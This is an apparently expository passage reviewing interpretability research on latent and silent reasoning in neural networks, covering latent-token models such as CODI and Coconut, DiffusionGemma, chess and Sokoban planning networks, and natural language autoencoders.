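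One of the clearest early results came in 2025 from a CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B. In one of its test problems, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, and then every member recruits 2 more. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24.

The experimenters applied the logit lens to the latent tokens and found the 8 in the third token and the 16 in the fifth. The same pattern held across 1,000 problems made from 20 templates, even for problems the model got wrong. The final answer did not show up in the latent tokens, which is consistent with CODI's training data, where the written solutions left out the last step.

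The experimenters then replaced single latent tokens with averages taken from other problems. Accuracy didn't change when those problems had the same intermediate value. When they had a different value, replacing the third or fifth token lowered accuracy noticeably, but replacing any other token made no difference. In a stricter test, they gave the fifth token a specific new value. For example, changing the 16 to 20 should change the answer to 8 + 20 = 28. The model gave the predicted answer much more often than after a random replacement, but still not very often. The original question remained in the prompt, and the model had already worked out part of the solution while reading it.

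To close off that route, the experimenters averaged the prompt's activations over 50 versions with different numbers, which obscured the numbers but kept the problem's structure. Accuracy fell almost to zero. Restoring the original latent tokens raised it to about 20 percent, compared with 55 percent for the intact model. Latent tokens averaged over other problems with the same intermediate values, 8 and 16, worked equally well, so those values made up most of the useful information in the tokens.

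The experimenters also tested whether latent tokens improve the model's answers. CODI's developers had reported a gain of 24.7 percentage points on school word problems over a model trained to answer directly. But that model had never seen a written solution, so the gain could have come from the training data. The experimenters therefore trained one model to answer in three ways. It scored 36.7 percent when it answered directly, 41.6 percent with latent tokens and 42.1 percent with written steps.

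They warned that their templates always had exactly two intermediate values, and that a model trained without written reasoning to learn from might encode its reasoning in a more unusual way. A larger model working on less structured problems might also be harder to interpret.

### Whether the models need their latent tokens

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this on more models and tasks in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8k-Aug, a set of school word problems, and on two sets of logic problems, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. The logic problems give invented facts, such as "every bompus is a wumpus", and the model has to work out which category someone belongs to.

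Each model normally used six latent tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the reasoning off after anywhere from zero to five and made the model answer. The table gives the average share of its reasoning that a model needed before its answer stopped changing:

| Base model and task | Written steps | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, word problems | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-2, ProsQA | 98% | 0% | 4% |
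| GPT-2, PrOntoQA | 47% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Llama, word problems | 91% | 23% | 38% |
| Llama, ProsQA | 75% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Llama, PrOntoQA | 55% | 0% | 0.7% |

On the logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answer without latent tokens. The probability of that answer also barely changed, so the tokens did little to make the models more confident. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also replaced each latent token with its average over many problems, which removes anything specific to one problem. This changed accuracy on the logic sets by at most 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy on word problems fell by 6 to 32 points, so the models do use problem-specific information from the tokens there.

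A model can use latent tokens without performing better because of them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models with three modes, as in the earlier CODI experiment. On word problems, the Coconut models did about as well answering directly as with latent tokens. The CODI version of GPT-2 scored 5.9 points higher with them, while the CODI version of Llama did slightly worse. So a model can come to rely on its latent tokens when it has them and still be able to reach the answer another way when it doesn't.

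### The dispute over parallel search

The results on ProsQA contradict the well-known proposal by Hao and colleagues that Coconut avoids backtracking because one latent vector can hold several categories at once. In a written chain of thought, a model names one category at a time, so it has to go back and try again if it follows a dead end.

Zhu and colleagues worked this idea out in theory. Let R(i) be the set of categories that the solver can reach in i steps, and let e(u) be the vector for category u. The i-th latent token is then

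v(i) = average of e(u) over all u in R(i)

Suppose Tom is both a bompus and a lempus. The first latent token is halfway between the vectors for "bompus" and "lempus". The next pass simultaneously looks up what every bompus is and what every lempus is, and averages the results. This is a breadth-first search that needs only one latent token per level, however many branches there are.

Two studies gave evidence for the claim. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer Coconut model from scratch on a version of ProsQA, and its latent tokens were more similar to reachable categories than to unreachable ones. When Hao and colleagues let their model switch to writing after a few latent tokens, the probabilities it gave to possible next categories resembled a search tree. Coconut also did well in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's own tests, where the GPT-2 version scored 98 percent on ProsQA, compared with 74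 percent for written reasoning and 76 percent for a model trained only to answer directly.

That lead over direct answers disappeared when Dilgren and Wiegreffe gave all three modes the same training. The three-mode Coconut model based on GPT-2 scored 94.2 percent both with six latent tokens and with none. They also reinterpreted the earlier readings. Hao and colleagues had found that the first latent token gives most of its probability to one category and some to a second and third. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the leading category is the model's final answer, so the answer is nearly settled by then. A model trained on half-written solutions will also continue one in writing when asked to, whether or not it needs those steps.

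None of this rules out the model searching while it reads the question. For PrOntoQA, the model may not need to search at all. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that a solver can get every problem right by always moving to the category with the most onward links, which it can find by counting how often each name appears.

Both sides may be right about the models they studied. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) found in *The Illusion of Superposition?* that models trained from scratch to use latent tokens carry out a parallel search on ProsQA, but models adapted from an existing language model do not. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that nobody knows whether the result for models trained from scratch extends beyond two-layer models.

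Whether a latent token appears to hold two options at once can depend on how it is read. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) used yes-or-no questions that a model sometimes answered "yes" and sometimes "no", and measured the probability of the less likely answer at every latent token. When they scored "yes" and "no" in the model's usual answer format, one of them dominated from early on. When they placed the same vector in a separate test prompt, both kept substantial support until the last step. The vectors apparently still contained information about the losing answer after the model had begun to favour the other. Keeping information about both answers is much less than a search, which would have to extend several branches and compare them.

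### Reading whole solutions

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for solutions in the latent tokens of the word problems, since only those problems required them. They applied the logit lens to every latent token and kept the ten highest-ranked words for each. They then worked backwards from the answer through a known solution, checking whether the numbers going into each step appeared before its result.

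In one problem, the task is to find how long someone spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. In the Coconut version of GPT-2, the steps of the expected solution appeared in the expected order: the second latent token showed 30, the fifth showed 40, and the seventh reading showed 70, the answer.

The method's success rate depends on what counts as success. For problems that this model answered correctly, the method found the full original solution 54 percent of the time. Accepting other valid solutions raised the figure to 65 percent. Numbers such as the 3 and the 10 are already in the question, so the model may not need to copy them into a latent token. If the search takes them from the question, the figure is 93 percent. For the other three models it is 65 to 71 percent, but only 8 to 17 percent if every number has to appear in the latent tokens, because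 those models mostly store results there and not inputs. None of the models showed which operation it was using.

Chance explains little of this, because when Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for the solutions to five other problems with the same number of steps, they found at least one of them only 2 to 8 percent of the time.

Some of the failures also look like limits of the method. In one problem, the model added 36, 46 and 40 in one step, while the listed solution first added two of them. In another, it seems to have stored 30 percent as "30", while the search looked for 30 and 100. The number of steps is a more serious problem. For Coconut on GPT-2, the share of solutions found fell from 99 percent for two-step problems to 38 percent for five-step ones, and for CODI on GPT-2 it fell from 85 to 20 percent.

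The readings can also reveal mistakes. One problem asks how much money Bailey had at the start if she receives 5 dollars a week for 8 weeks and ends up with 100 dollars. The correct steps are 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. The latent tokens showed 40 and then 140, with 60 further down the list. The model had added 40 to 100 instead of subtracting it, and it answered 140.

### Checking a solution without an answer key

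Someone monitoring a model in practice would not have a list of accepted solutions, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe devised a method that proposes steps and tests them by editing the question.

One of their examples concerns Ali, who has 22 medals, and Izzy, who has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out, and the question asks for the total. In the CODI version of Llama, the top number in the third latent token was 17. The method lists ways to get 17 from the numbers available so far, and finds 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10. It then changes one number in the question at a time and runs the model again:

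| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | The token shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

Only 22 − 5 fits all three. The method then confirms 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390 in the same way, and links the steps into a full solution.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran this method on 460 problems in which every number was different and took up a single token. They made three edits for each step. For Coconut on GPT-2, the method confirmed a complete solution for 93 percent of correct answers when it required at least one successful prediction per step, 84 percent when it required two, and 67 percent when it required all three. Requiring only one is a weak standard, since the first edit in the table could not distinguish the two candidates.

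For wrong answers, the rate was up to 62 percentage points lower. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps on these problems and so is more likely to miscalculate. The test's design probably matters too, because if a model adds 22 and 17 and gets 38, the method may find no simple sum that yields 38, and the result may not change as expected when a number in the question does. Failure to confirm a solution could therefore be a sign that an answer is unreliable, but it wouldn't show what went wrong.

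Confirming a step shows that a latent token changes with the question in the way that step implies, but not that later steps use the token. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge this and offer the recovered solutions as plausible hypotheses. Replacing the fifth token in the team problem gives better evidence of use, but on a much narrower set of problems.

### What happens in longer chains

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan explore what happens as the number of steps grows. They trained a three-layer CODI model on problems in which each step multiplies the current value by a new number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 7, 4 and 3, the first step gives 7 × 4 + 1 = 29. The second gives 29 × 3 + 1 = 88, whose remainder is 38.

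On these two-step problems, the middle value (here 29) was readable in all six latent tokens. The model copied the last input, the 3, directly from the question to the answer position and did the final step there. When Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from attending to the latent tokens and the markers around them, accuracy dropped to 3.8 percent.

They also corrupted the second input and then restored activations from a normal run, one position at a time. Restoring the opening marker brought accuracy back to 100 percent. Restoring the first latent token recovered about 80 percent and the second about 70 percent, but restoring later ones recovered nothing. As with the countries in Merin's experiment, the value could still be read after the point where changing it no longer affected the answer.

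On three-step problems, both intermediate values were readable. On problems with four or more steps, usually only the last one or two were readable, even with 31 steps. Giving the model up to 20 latent tokens did not make more of these values readable.

Liang and Pan attribute this to how much the answer depends on earlier steps. Modulo 50, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 turns both 3 and 8 into 31, so the later results are the same for either starting value. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50 and merge values in this way. Only about 1 percent of five-step runs have no merging. The model can therefore often do well by tracking the last few steps and only a rough summary of the earlier ones.

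If the modulus is a prime such as 41, no step merges different values. Accuracy fell sharply in this case, and even the last intermediate value was no longer readable. The same pattern appeared in a task without arithmetic, where each step applies a rule that moves the system from one state to another. In long chains, the last intermediate state stayed readable if some rules merged states, but not if every rule only rearranged them, as the cup shuffles do.

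A solver could group the steps of the polynomial task, which Liang and Pan call strictly sequential. Multiplying by 3 and adding 1, then multiplying by 4 and adding 1, is the same as multiplying by 12 and adding 5. A model that grouped steps this way would not need to form every intermediate value, so a missing value doesn't prove that the model failed to do the work. Grouping also works for prime moduli, so the model may have failed at modulus 41 because training couldn't find a solution, not because the model lacked depth.

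### Which latent tokens affect the answer

Li, Bai and colleagues measured the influence of each latent token by setting it to zero and letting the model continue. They tested Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, Llama 1B and Qwen3-4B. On school word problems, zeroing one of the six tokens changed roughly 10 to 20 percent of answers in several models, and more in some. On common-sense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10 percent. The effect was often largest for a token in the middle. It was larger for Coconut than for CODI, and smaller in stronger models. A vector of zeros is unlike anything a model processes in normal use, so some answers may have changed because zeroing disrupted the model in general, rather than because the token's information was missing.

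They also traced how far the effect of zeroing one token spreads. They stopped the model at each later token and measured how much the probabilities for the correct answer had shifted. In written reasoning, each step mainly affected the next one. Latent tokens often had their strongest effect several steps later, and in Coconut the early tokens often affected the last one most.

Ordinary arithmetic can produce that pattern. In the team problem, the last step adds the 8 to the 16, so the third latent token should affect the answer directly as well as through the fifth. A tester would need to compare the influence pattern with the structure of each problem to find out whether the model does anything more unusual.

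Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, worked with larger models, up to Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They had the same kind of model solve each problem in writing and saved its activation at the end of each written step. They then trained a linear map to predict that activation from the matching latent tokens. Cosine similarity to the saved activations was 0.61 higher for the mapped latent tokens than for the unmapped ones. When the latent tokens were read through the output layer, the top word was right 38 percent of the time.

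Chang and colleagues conclude that latent tokens are compressed but faithful versions of the written steps. This conclusion calls for caution, because the latent tokens had little influence on most answers in their own interventions. When they removed all the latent tokens, only 10.7 percent of answers changed. When they moved all the latent tokens from one problem to another, 2.5 percent changed, compared with 95 percent when they moved a written chain of thought. A linear map could also score well partly by learning what all second steps have in common, or by picking up information about the question that both activations share. Shuffling problems with the same number of steps would test for this.

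Small edits had more effect than removal. Nudging one early latent token in a direction that favours the correct answer changed 24 percent of answers, but finding that direction required knowing the correct answer. Practical versions of these edits raised accuracy on mathematical problems by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points.

### Huginn's changing codes

The looped model Huginn has been much harder to read. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, by Lu, Yang and colleagues, found that the intermediate value and the answer rose through the ranking together, and that a lens's output depends heavily on where in the loop one applies it.

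Lu and colleagues studied problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 with the logit lens and a second lens that first runs the activation through Huginn's last two layers, which normally prepare the output. The logit lens mostly showed numbers after the first three layers of the loop, but words such as "friendships" and "impulse" after the fourth. The second lens showed numbers in nearly all the readings after the fourth layer and in almost none after the first two. A tester who had tried only the logit lens after the fourth layer would have concluded that Huginn was not representing numbers. The fourth layer's output has to work as input to both the next round of the loop and the final layers, which may be why its format is different.

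The choice of model limits the result, because Huginn got only 19 percent of these simple problems right. On school word problems without written steps, its accuracy rose from 3.1 percent with 4 loops to 4.9 percent with 32, then levelled off. With written steps, it reached at least 24.9 percent. The loops may have contained little multi-step reasoning to find, and Lu and colleagues say their tools could have missed a subtler kind.

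### A larger model whose vectors are made of words

DiffusionGemma, Google's 26-billion-parameter text diffusion model, passes vectors between steps in another way. It starts each block of text from random tokens and revises it up to 48 times. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, examined how much of this process people can read.

Each revision receives the current draft plus one vector for every position. The vector is a weighted average of word embeddings:

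s = sum of p(w) × e(w) over all words w

Here p(w) is the probability that the model currently gives to word w at that position, and e(w) is the word's embedding. If the model gives "spider" a probability of 70 percent and "ant" the other 30 percent, the vector is 0.7 × e(spider) + 0.3 × e(ant).

If nobody can read what passes between revisions, DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is at most 608,016, or 28.6 times the figure for the ordinary Gemma 4 model it is based on. In practice, it often stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would cut this upper bound to about a third. If people can read both the drafts and the vectors, the figure is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

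To find out which figure applies, Engels and colleagues restricted each vector to a few words. Keeping only the eight most likely words, or only those with a probability above 3 percent, left scores on coding, mathematics and science tests unchanged. They then examined the surviving words in 800 conversations. With the probability cut-off, most were the word that ended up at that position, a close relative of it, or a word that ended up nearby. With the eight-word limit, many made no sense, because when one word has nearly all the probability, the other seven are close to arbitrary.

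The follow-up paper *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning* reports that even the single most likely token is largely enough. Stricter limits lowered scores in the original tests, but the follow-up found that the model often got stuck repeating one token. Slower, gentler revisions mostly prevented this.

The same work found a few cases where the rest of the vector matters. When asked to pick a letter and then write the one three places later, the model wrote "G, J". The experimenters then raised H's probability in the first slot but kept G the most likely letter. This raised the probability of K, three places after H, in the second slot. When they added several letters at once, the probabilities of the matching answers rose together more often than chance would predict. The model was evidently shifting more than one letter in parallel, much as the theory of Coconut's search describes. They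 found no such effect when the task was to multiply a letter's position by 3. Even in the shifting task, the vector was a readable mixture of letters.

As with the J-lens, readable variables don't reveal the algorithm, a limit the DeepMind team acknowledges in *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*. Any word in the draft can change at any revision, and later words can influence earlier ones. The follow-up found that on easier problems the answer often settles before the reasoning that precedes it in the text, so someone reading the final text from left to right would get the order of events wrong.

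### How much depends on learning from written steps

Training on human language shaped the vectors in all of the models that are easiest to read. CODI's latent tokens even leave out the last step, as the written solutions do. To test this dependence, Liang and Pan removed only the training term that pulls the student towards the teacher, and the late intermediate values stayed readable. Those values disappeared from the readings when the researchers also stopped training the model to write out its steps. This doesn't establish whether the model then used an unreadable code or stopped using its latent tokens for the calculation.

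The effect of size is less clear. For Coconut, the share of solutions that Dilgren and Wiegreffe could confirm fell by up to 49 percentage points between GPT-2 and Llama 1B, which is about ten times larger. For CODI, the same switch changed the share by at most 8 points. DiffusionGemma is far larger than either model and its vectors remain readable, but its design forces them to be mixtures of words. Engels and colleagues warn that a different design, or heavy training on final answers alone, could make such vectors much harder to read.

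Training also puts little pressure on these models to develop an encoding that people can't read. On word problems, latent tokens usually do no better than written steps, even where they clearly beat direct answers. When all modes shared the same training, the largest gain over direct answers was about 6 points on GSM8k-Aug, but the CODI model that solved the team problem gained almost 16 points on MultiArith, another set of word problems. If a future model could solve problems with latent tokens that it could not solve by writing, its training would reward more useful vectors whether or not people could read them.

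## Logic, search and planning, where the steps are not numbers

In arithmetic, an intermediate step produces a number that a tester can work out beforehand. A step in a deduction or a search may instead produce a derived statement, such as "C is true", or a subgoal, which is a statement that the solver hasn't established but that would help if it were true. A search also has a frontier, which is the set of possibilities still open, and rejected branches, which the solver tried and gave up. Rejected branches rarely appear in a tidy written solution, even if they took most of the work.

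### One deduction, two traces

Suppose that A is true and that there are five rules:

- A implies B.
- B implies C.
- C implies D.
- A implies E.
- F implies D.

The question is whether D is true. The first three rules determine the answer, and the last two are distractors. A forward-chaining solver starts from the facts and applies every rule whose condition it has established, while a backward-chaining solver starts from the question and looks for rules that would answer it.

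| Round | Forward chaining establishes | Backward chaining looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B and E | C or F |
| 2 | C | B (no rule or fact gives F, so the solver drops it) |
| 3 | D | A, which is a given fact |

Both methods reach the answer in three rounds and go through B and C, but in opposite orders. A tester who expects B and then C would mark down a correct reading of a model that works backwards, so the tester has to guess the method before looking for values. The distractors help with this guess, because only forward chaining visits E and only backward chaining visits F.

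A lens that outputs single words would show "B" both for a forward solver, which has proved B, and for a backward solver, which still has to prove it. The tester can tell them apart by deleting the fact that A is true. A forward solver then derives nothing, but a backward solver still goes through C, F and B before it fails. A third kind of solver might join neighbouring rules, as with the shuffled cups, and form "A implies C", which is a new rule rather than a statement about C.

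Some problems are much easier to solve in one direction than the other. In a tree, each node has one parent but may have several children, so climbing from a goal to the root involves no choices, while descending from the root involves one at every fork. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) points out that a solver who wants the root-to-goal path therefore has to find the reverse path first.

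### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

One of the earliest and most complete recoveries of such a procedure comes from *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024). The transformer had six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters, and was trained to write the path from the root of a tree to a goal. Each prompt listed the links of a random tree with 16 nodes, then named the goal and the root. The network got 99.7 percent of new trees right.

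Suppose the path is 1, 4, 7, 9, 12. Nothing near node 1 indicates which branch leads to 12, so the network has to trace the route before it can write the 4. The first layer records each node's parent. Layer 2 looks up the parent of 12 and finds 9, layer 3 finds 7, and layer 4 finds 4, which the network writes. Since the first layer only prepares the links, six layers can follow at most five of them.

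To test this account, the experimenters replaced the output of one attention head with its output on a different tree. If the head in layer 3 passes on only the node two links above the goal, its output on any tree with the same node in that position should work equally well. For paths of up to five links, the network kept close to 100 percent of its performance. Ordinary patching shows that an activation matters, while this test also checks that the network uses no information in it beyond what the account describes.

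On longer paths, the network used positions that held nothing useful, such as commas, to climb from other nodes in parallel. It then joined these partial paths at the last position. Corrupting those extra positions had no effect on paths of up to four links, little effect at five, and a large effect beyond that. As a fallback, the last two layers also favoured children that had children of their own, a sensible guess when the goal is far away.

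Brinkmann and colleagues knew to look for partial paths only because they had first used the attention patterns to work out which nodes each position had collected. A tester who expected a single climb from the goal would have missed these paths. A probe then recovered them with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 93 percent. Their analysis covers only prompts that list the links from the leaves upwards, and they don't know whether large language models solve the task in the same way.

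### Which rule applies

*A Implies B* (2024) examined deduction in much larger models (Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B). A typical problem gives two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and three facts, that A is true, B is false and D is true. The task is to find the truth value of C. After a few worked examples, the models write a short proof that begins "A is true". Before writing that first letter, a model has to find the rule about C, check the facts about A and B, and ignore the rule about E.

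The experimenters changed the question from C to E, which changes the correct first letter from A to D, and patched attention-head activations from one version into the other. In Gemma-2-9B they found four groups of heads, 13 in all. The first group finds the rule the question is about, the second moves this information to the last position, the third collects the relevant facts, and the fourth picks the letter. When these 13 heads kept their normal activations and every other head received activations from the altered question, the model kept 94 percent of its preference for the right letter. Removing any one group from the set eliminated most or all of that preference.

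This order resembles backward chaining, since the model starts from the question and looks for a rule with a matching conclusion. The model does little of the work before the question appears, even though it has already read every rule and fact, so a tester who looked for "C is true" at the end of the list of facts would probably find nothing. Three-layer transformers trained on the same puzzles did start work before the question, and their second layer already contained part of the answer. The method therefore depends on the model as well as the problem, and a small network may be a poor guide to a large one. Even Gemma-2-27B differed somewhat from the 9B version, with more of its steps running in parallel.

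The evidence mostly identifies which text the attention heads read from, not a vector that means "C is true". Each question also involves only one rule, and the paper leaves longer chains to future work, so these experiments can't show what happens when a deduction needs more steps than the model's layers can carry out. Even with one rule, accuracy was limited, at about 70 percent for Mistral, 83 percent for Gemma-2-9B on an easier version, and 86 percent for the 27B model.

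*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) applies similar patching to deductions that models write out. It alters a fact or a rule, then patches at one of two places. Patching at the altered words finds heads that read the fact or rule, and patching at the token just before the affected step finds heads that select which premise to use next.

### Moves that a chess network has not yet played

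In chess, the best line of play can serve as the answer key. Leela Chess Zero is a strong engine that normally searches through many positions. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search and studied the engine's 15-layer transformer, which chooses a move in a single pass. The network has one token for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine the activations at a particular square.

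In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook mates on h4. If the network Leela computes the mate in advance, information about it might be stored at h4 before the rook moves there. The experimenters tested this on about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. They replaced Leela's activations, one square at a time, with activations from a slightly altered board. In layer 10, replacing the activations at the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would cut a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Excluding that square, the first move's destination and the altered square, replacing the activations at the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average.

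An attention head in layer 12 often carries this information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Deleting that one connection had a large effect in more than 10 percent of puzzles. A simple probe predicted the third move's destination with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on a network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not establish that Leela compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that it does. When Cruz corrupted the squares that mattered to one good line, the network often switched to another. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves. The probe predicted the seventh move poorly, though still better than on a random network, and Cruz takes the seventh move to be near Leela's limit.

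That limit does not explain all of Leela's mistakes. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found thousands of puzzles in which the network ranked the correct move first at some middle layer but chose another move in the end. The look-ahead was still working, since a probe could read the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, and cutting the connection in layer 12 made the correct move less likely. About 87 percent of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, which the late layers usually replaced with a quieter move. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7 percent of the lost solutions. On a general set of puzzles, the same change raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, though it also made the network fail some that it had solved before.

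A tool could correctly report every step of Leela's look-ahead and still predict the wrong move, because late layers can override a correct solution. Sandmann and colleagues leave open whether this also happens in mathematical reasoning.

### Plans drawn on a Sokoban board

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The most thoroughly studied Sokoban network has three layers. It runs them three times before each move and carries its state over to the next. It learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding that the network often pauses for a few steps before acting, and that its plans change faster during these pauses.

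Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction in which the network would next push a box off it. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, so this network mixes the two directions of the worked deduction.

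To test whether the network followed these plans, the experimenters built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and its vector for the direction of the long route to the start of that route. When they did this at the third layer, the network pushed the box along the long route 80.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.1 percent when they added random vectors. The network's plans also improved when they made it stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers. Like a looped model, it can use more computation on a problem than one pass allows.

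Taufeeque and colleagues then found that researchers hardly need probes to read the network. It stores grids of numbers called channels, which serve different purposes. In some channels, a high number at a square means, for example, "push the box down from here". Erasing the contents of the 59 channels that hold routes lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels.

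They also worked out from the weights how the routes grow. Each update extends a route by a few squares. If the route hits a wall, the wall produces a negative number that spreads back along the route and erases it until an alternative can take over, so a reader can watch the network reject a branch. When they forced the number at the wall to be positive, the plan went straight through the wall. When two routes were equally good, both stayed active until the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When they removed the connections between the two routes, both remained.

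This network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and it failed on a 16 × 16 level with a long zigzag route. Multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.2 let it solve that level, and multiplying them by 1.4 let it solve a 40 × 40 level. So it already had a suitable method, but couldn't keep such a long plan stable. The researchers chose this change based on their account of the mechanism, so its success is good evidence for that account. The account is incomplete, though, because they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

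### How far ahead a model looks while it writes

The chess and Sokoban networks can't write anything down, so any planning has to happen in their activations. A language model that writes out its reasoning may plan much less. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* with Tele-Lens, a small trained network that takes one activation from a chain of thought and predicts the final answer, the next few tokens or the length of the whole chain. They used it on 12 sets of problems with two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the tasks.

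In one task, the model must say whether a chosen digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The prompt contains the whole sequence, so the model could in principle work out the answer before writing. Yet with one digit left to count, Tele-Lens gave the right answer a probability of about 51 percent, no better than guessing. After the last digit, that probability rose to 97 percent for the smaller model and 94 percent for Qwen3-32B. In another task, the links between points form either one large ring or two smaller ones, and the model must say whether two points lie on the same ring. The answer became readable only once the model had written out a complete path or ring.

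On questions about general knowledge, Tele-Lens often did better than chance from the first few tokens. But on almost every task, these early readings were less accurate than the model's answers when it had to respond immediately. Xu and colleagues conclude that the readings reflect a rough impression of the answer, not a finished silent derivation. In the smaller model, the tool's top five guesses included the right token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy mostly fell after that. In the counting task, a longer sequence needs a longer chain, so predicting the chain's length is not necessarily evidence of a plan.

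The two clearest results come from tasks in which the model never has to choose between possible next steps. It can count the next digit or follow the only link out of a point without first working out where the chain will end. In Brinkmann's trees, the network has to trace the route back from the goal before it can write the first node. In the counting task, Tele-Lens could also miss an intermediate value that the model was tracking correctly, because if about half the digits are the chosen one, even a perfect running count would give no information about the answer until the last digit. The results fit the idea that models use written text as working memory when they can, but they provide little evidence about how far ahead the same models can plan when a step requires it.

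### What the boards provided and a proof does not

The tasks in the tree, chess and Sokoban studies made the networks easier to interpret. Each network did one kind of task, and the researchers already knew its exact rules. The steps also had natural locations in the network. Information about a future chess move appeared at the square where the piece would land, and a Sokoban route was represented at the positions matching its squares on the board. The researchers also had reliable answers to check against, because a path in a tree is unique and the chess puzzles came with their best lines. In all these cases, as in the logic puzzles, the steps consisted of things already in the input, such as nodes, squares or letters.

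Proofs offer much less of this help. For example, there are several ways to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. One proof factors the expression into (n − 1) × n × (n + 1) and notes that three consecutive numbers always include an even number and a multiple of 3. Another checks the six possible remainders when n is divided by 6. A third shows that going from n to n + 1 adds 3n(n + 1), which is always a multiple of 6. A model that had silently found the first proof might represent the idea "three consecutive numbers", which is nowhere in the question. To train a probe for that idea, a tester would have to think of it first and then collect many problems that use it.

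Generated logic puzzles are a partial solution. If the tester invents the rules, a program can list every statement that follows from them, including distractors such as E, and every subgoal a backward solver might try. Testers could then add rules one at a time to find how many steps a tool can follow and where the model runs out of depth, which the propositional logic studies did not test. But the list uses only the puzzle's terms, and useful lemmas often introduce new ones.

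For real proofs, a tool would have to generate the lemma instead of choosing it from a list. A proof checker could then confirm that the lemma is true and that the conclusion follows from it. But a lemma the tool generated independently of the model could also pass this check, so the tester would still have to change the corresponding activation and see whether the model's proof changed with it.

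## Translating activations into words

A tool for reading silent proofs would have to describe lemmas that nobody had listed beforehand. Activation verbalisers, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations, can do this in principle because they can write anything, from "three consecutive numbers" to "12 × 3 = 36". For the same reason, a verbaliser can also write a plausible solution that it did not get from the activation.

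### From a vector to text and back

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that uses English text as the code, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two modified copies of the model under study:

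- The verbaliser receives a single activation, in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes four or five short passages about it. It has no access to the original text or to the model's answer.
- The reconstructor receives only those passages and outputs a vector.

Training pushes this vector towards the original:

loss = average of |h − AR(AV(h))|²

Here h is the activation scaled to length 1, AV is the verbaliser, and AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which favours descriptions that let the reconstructor approximate h most closely.

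Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss ÷ average of |h − mean|²

A reconstructor that always output the average activation would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Anthropic's NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8. Each NLA reads one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

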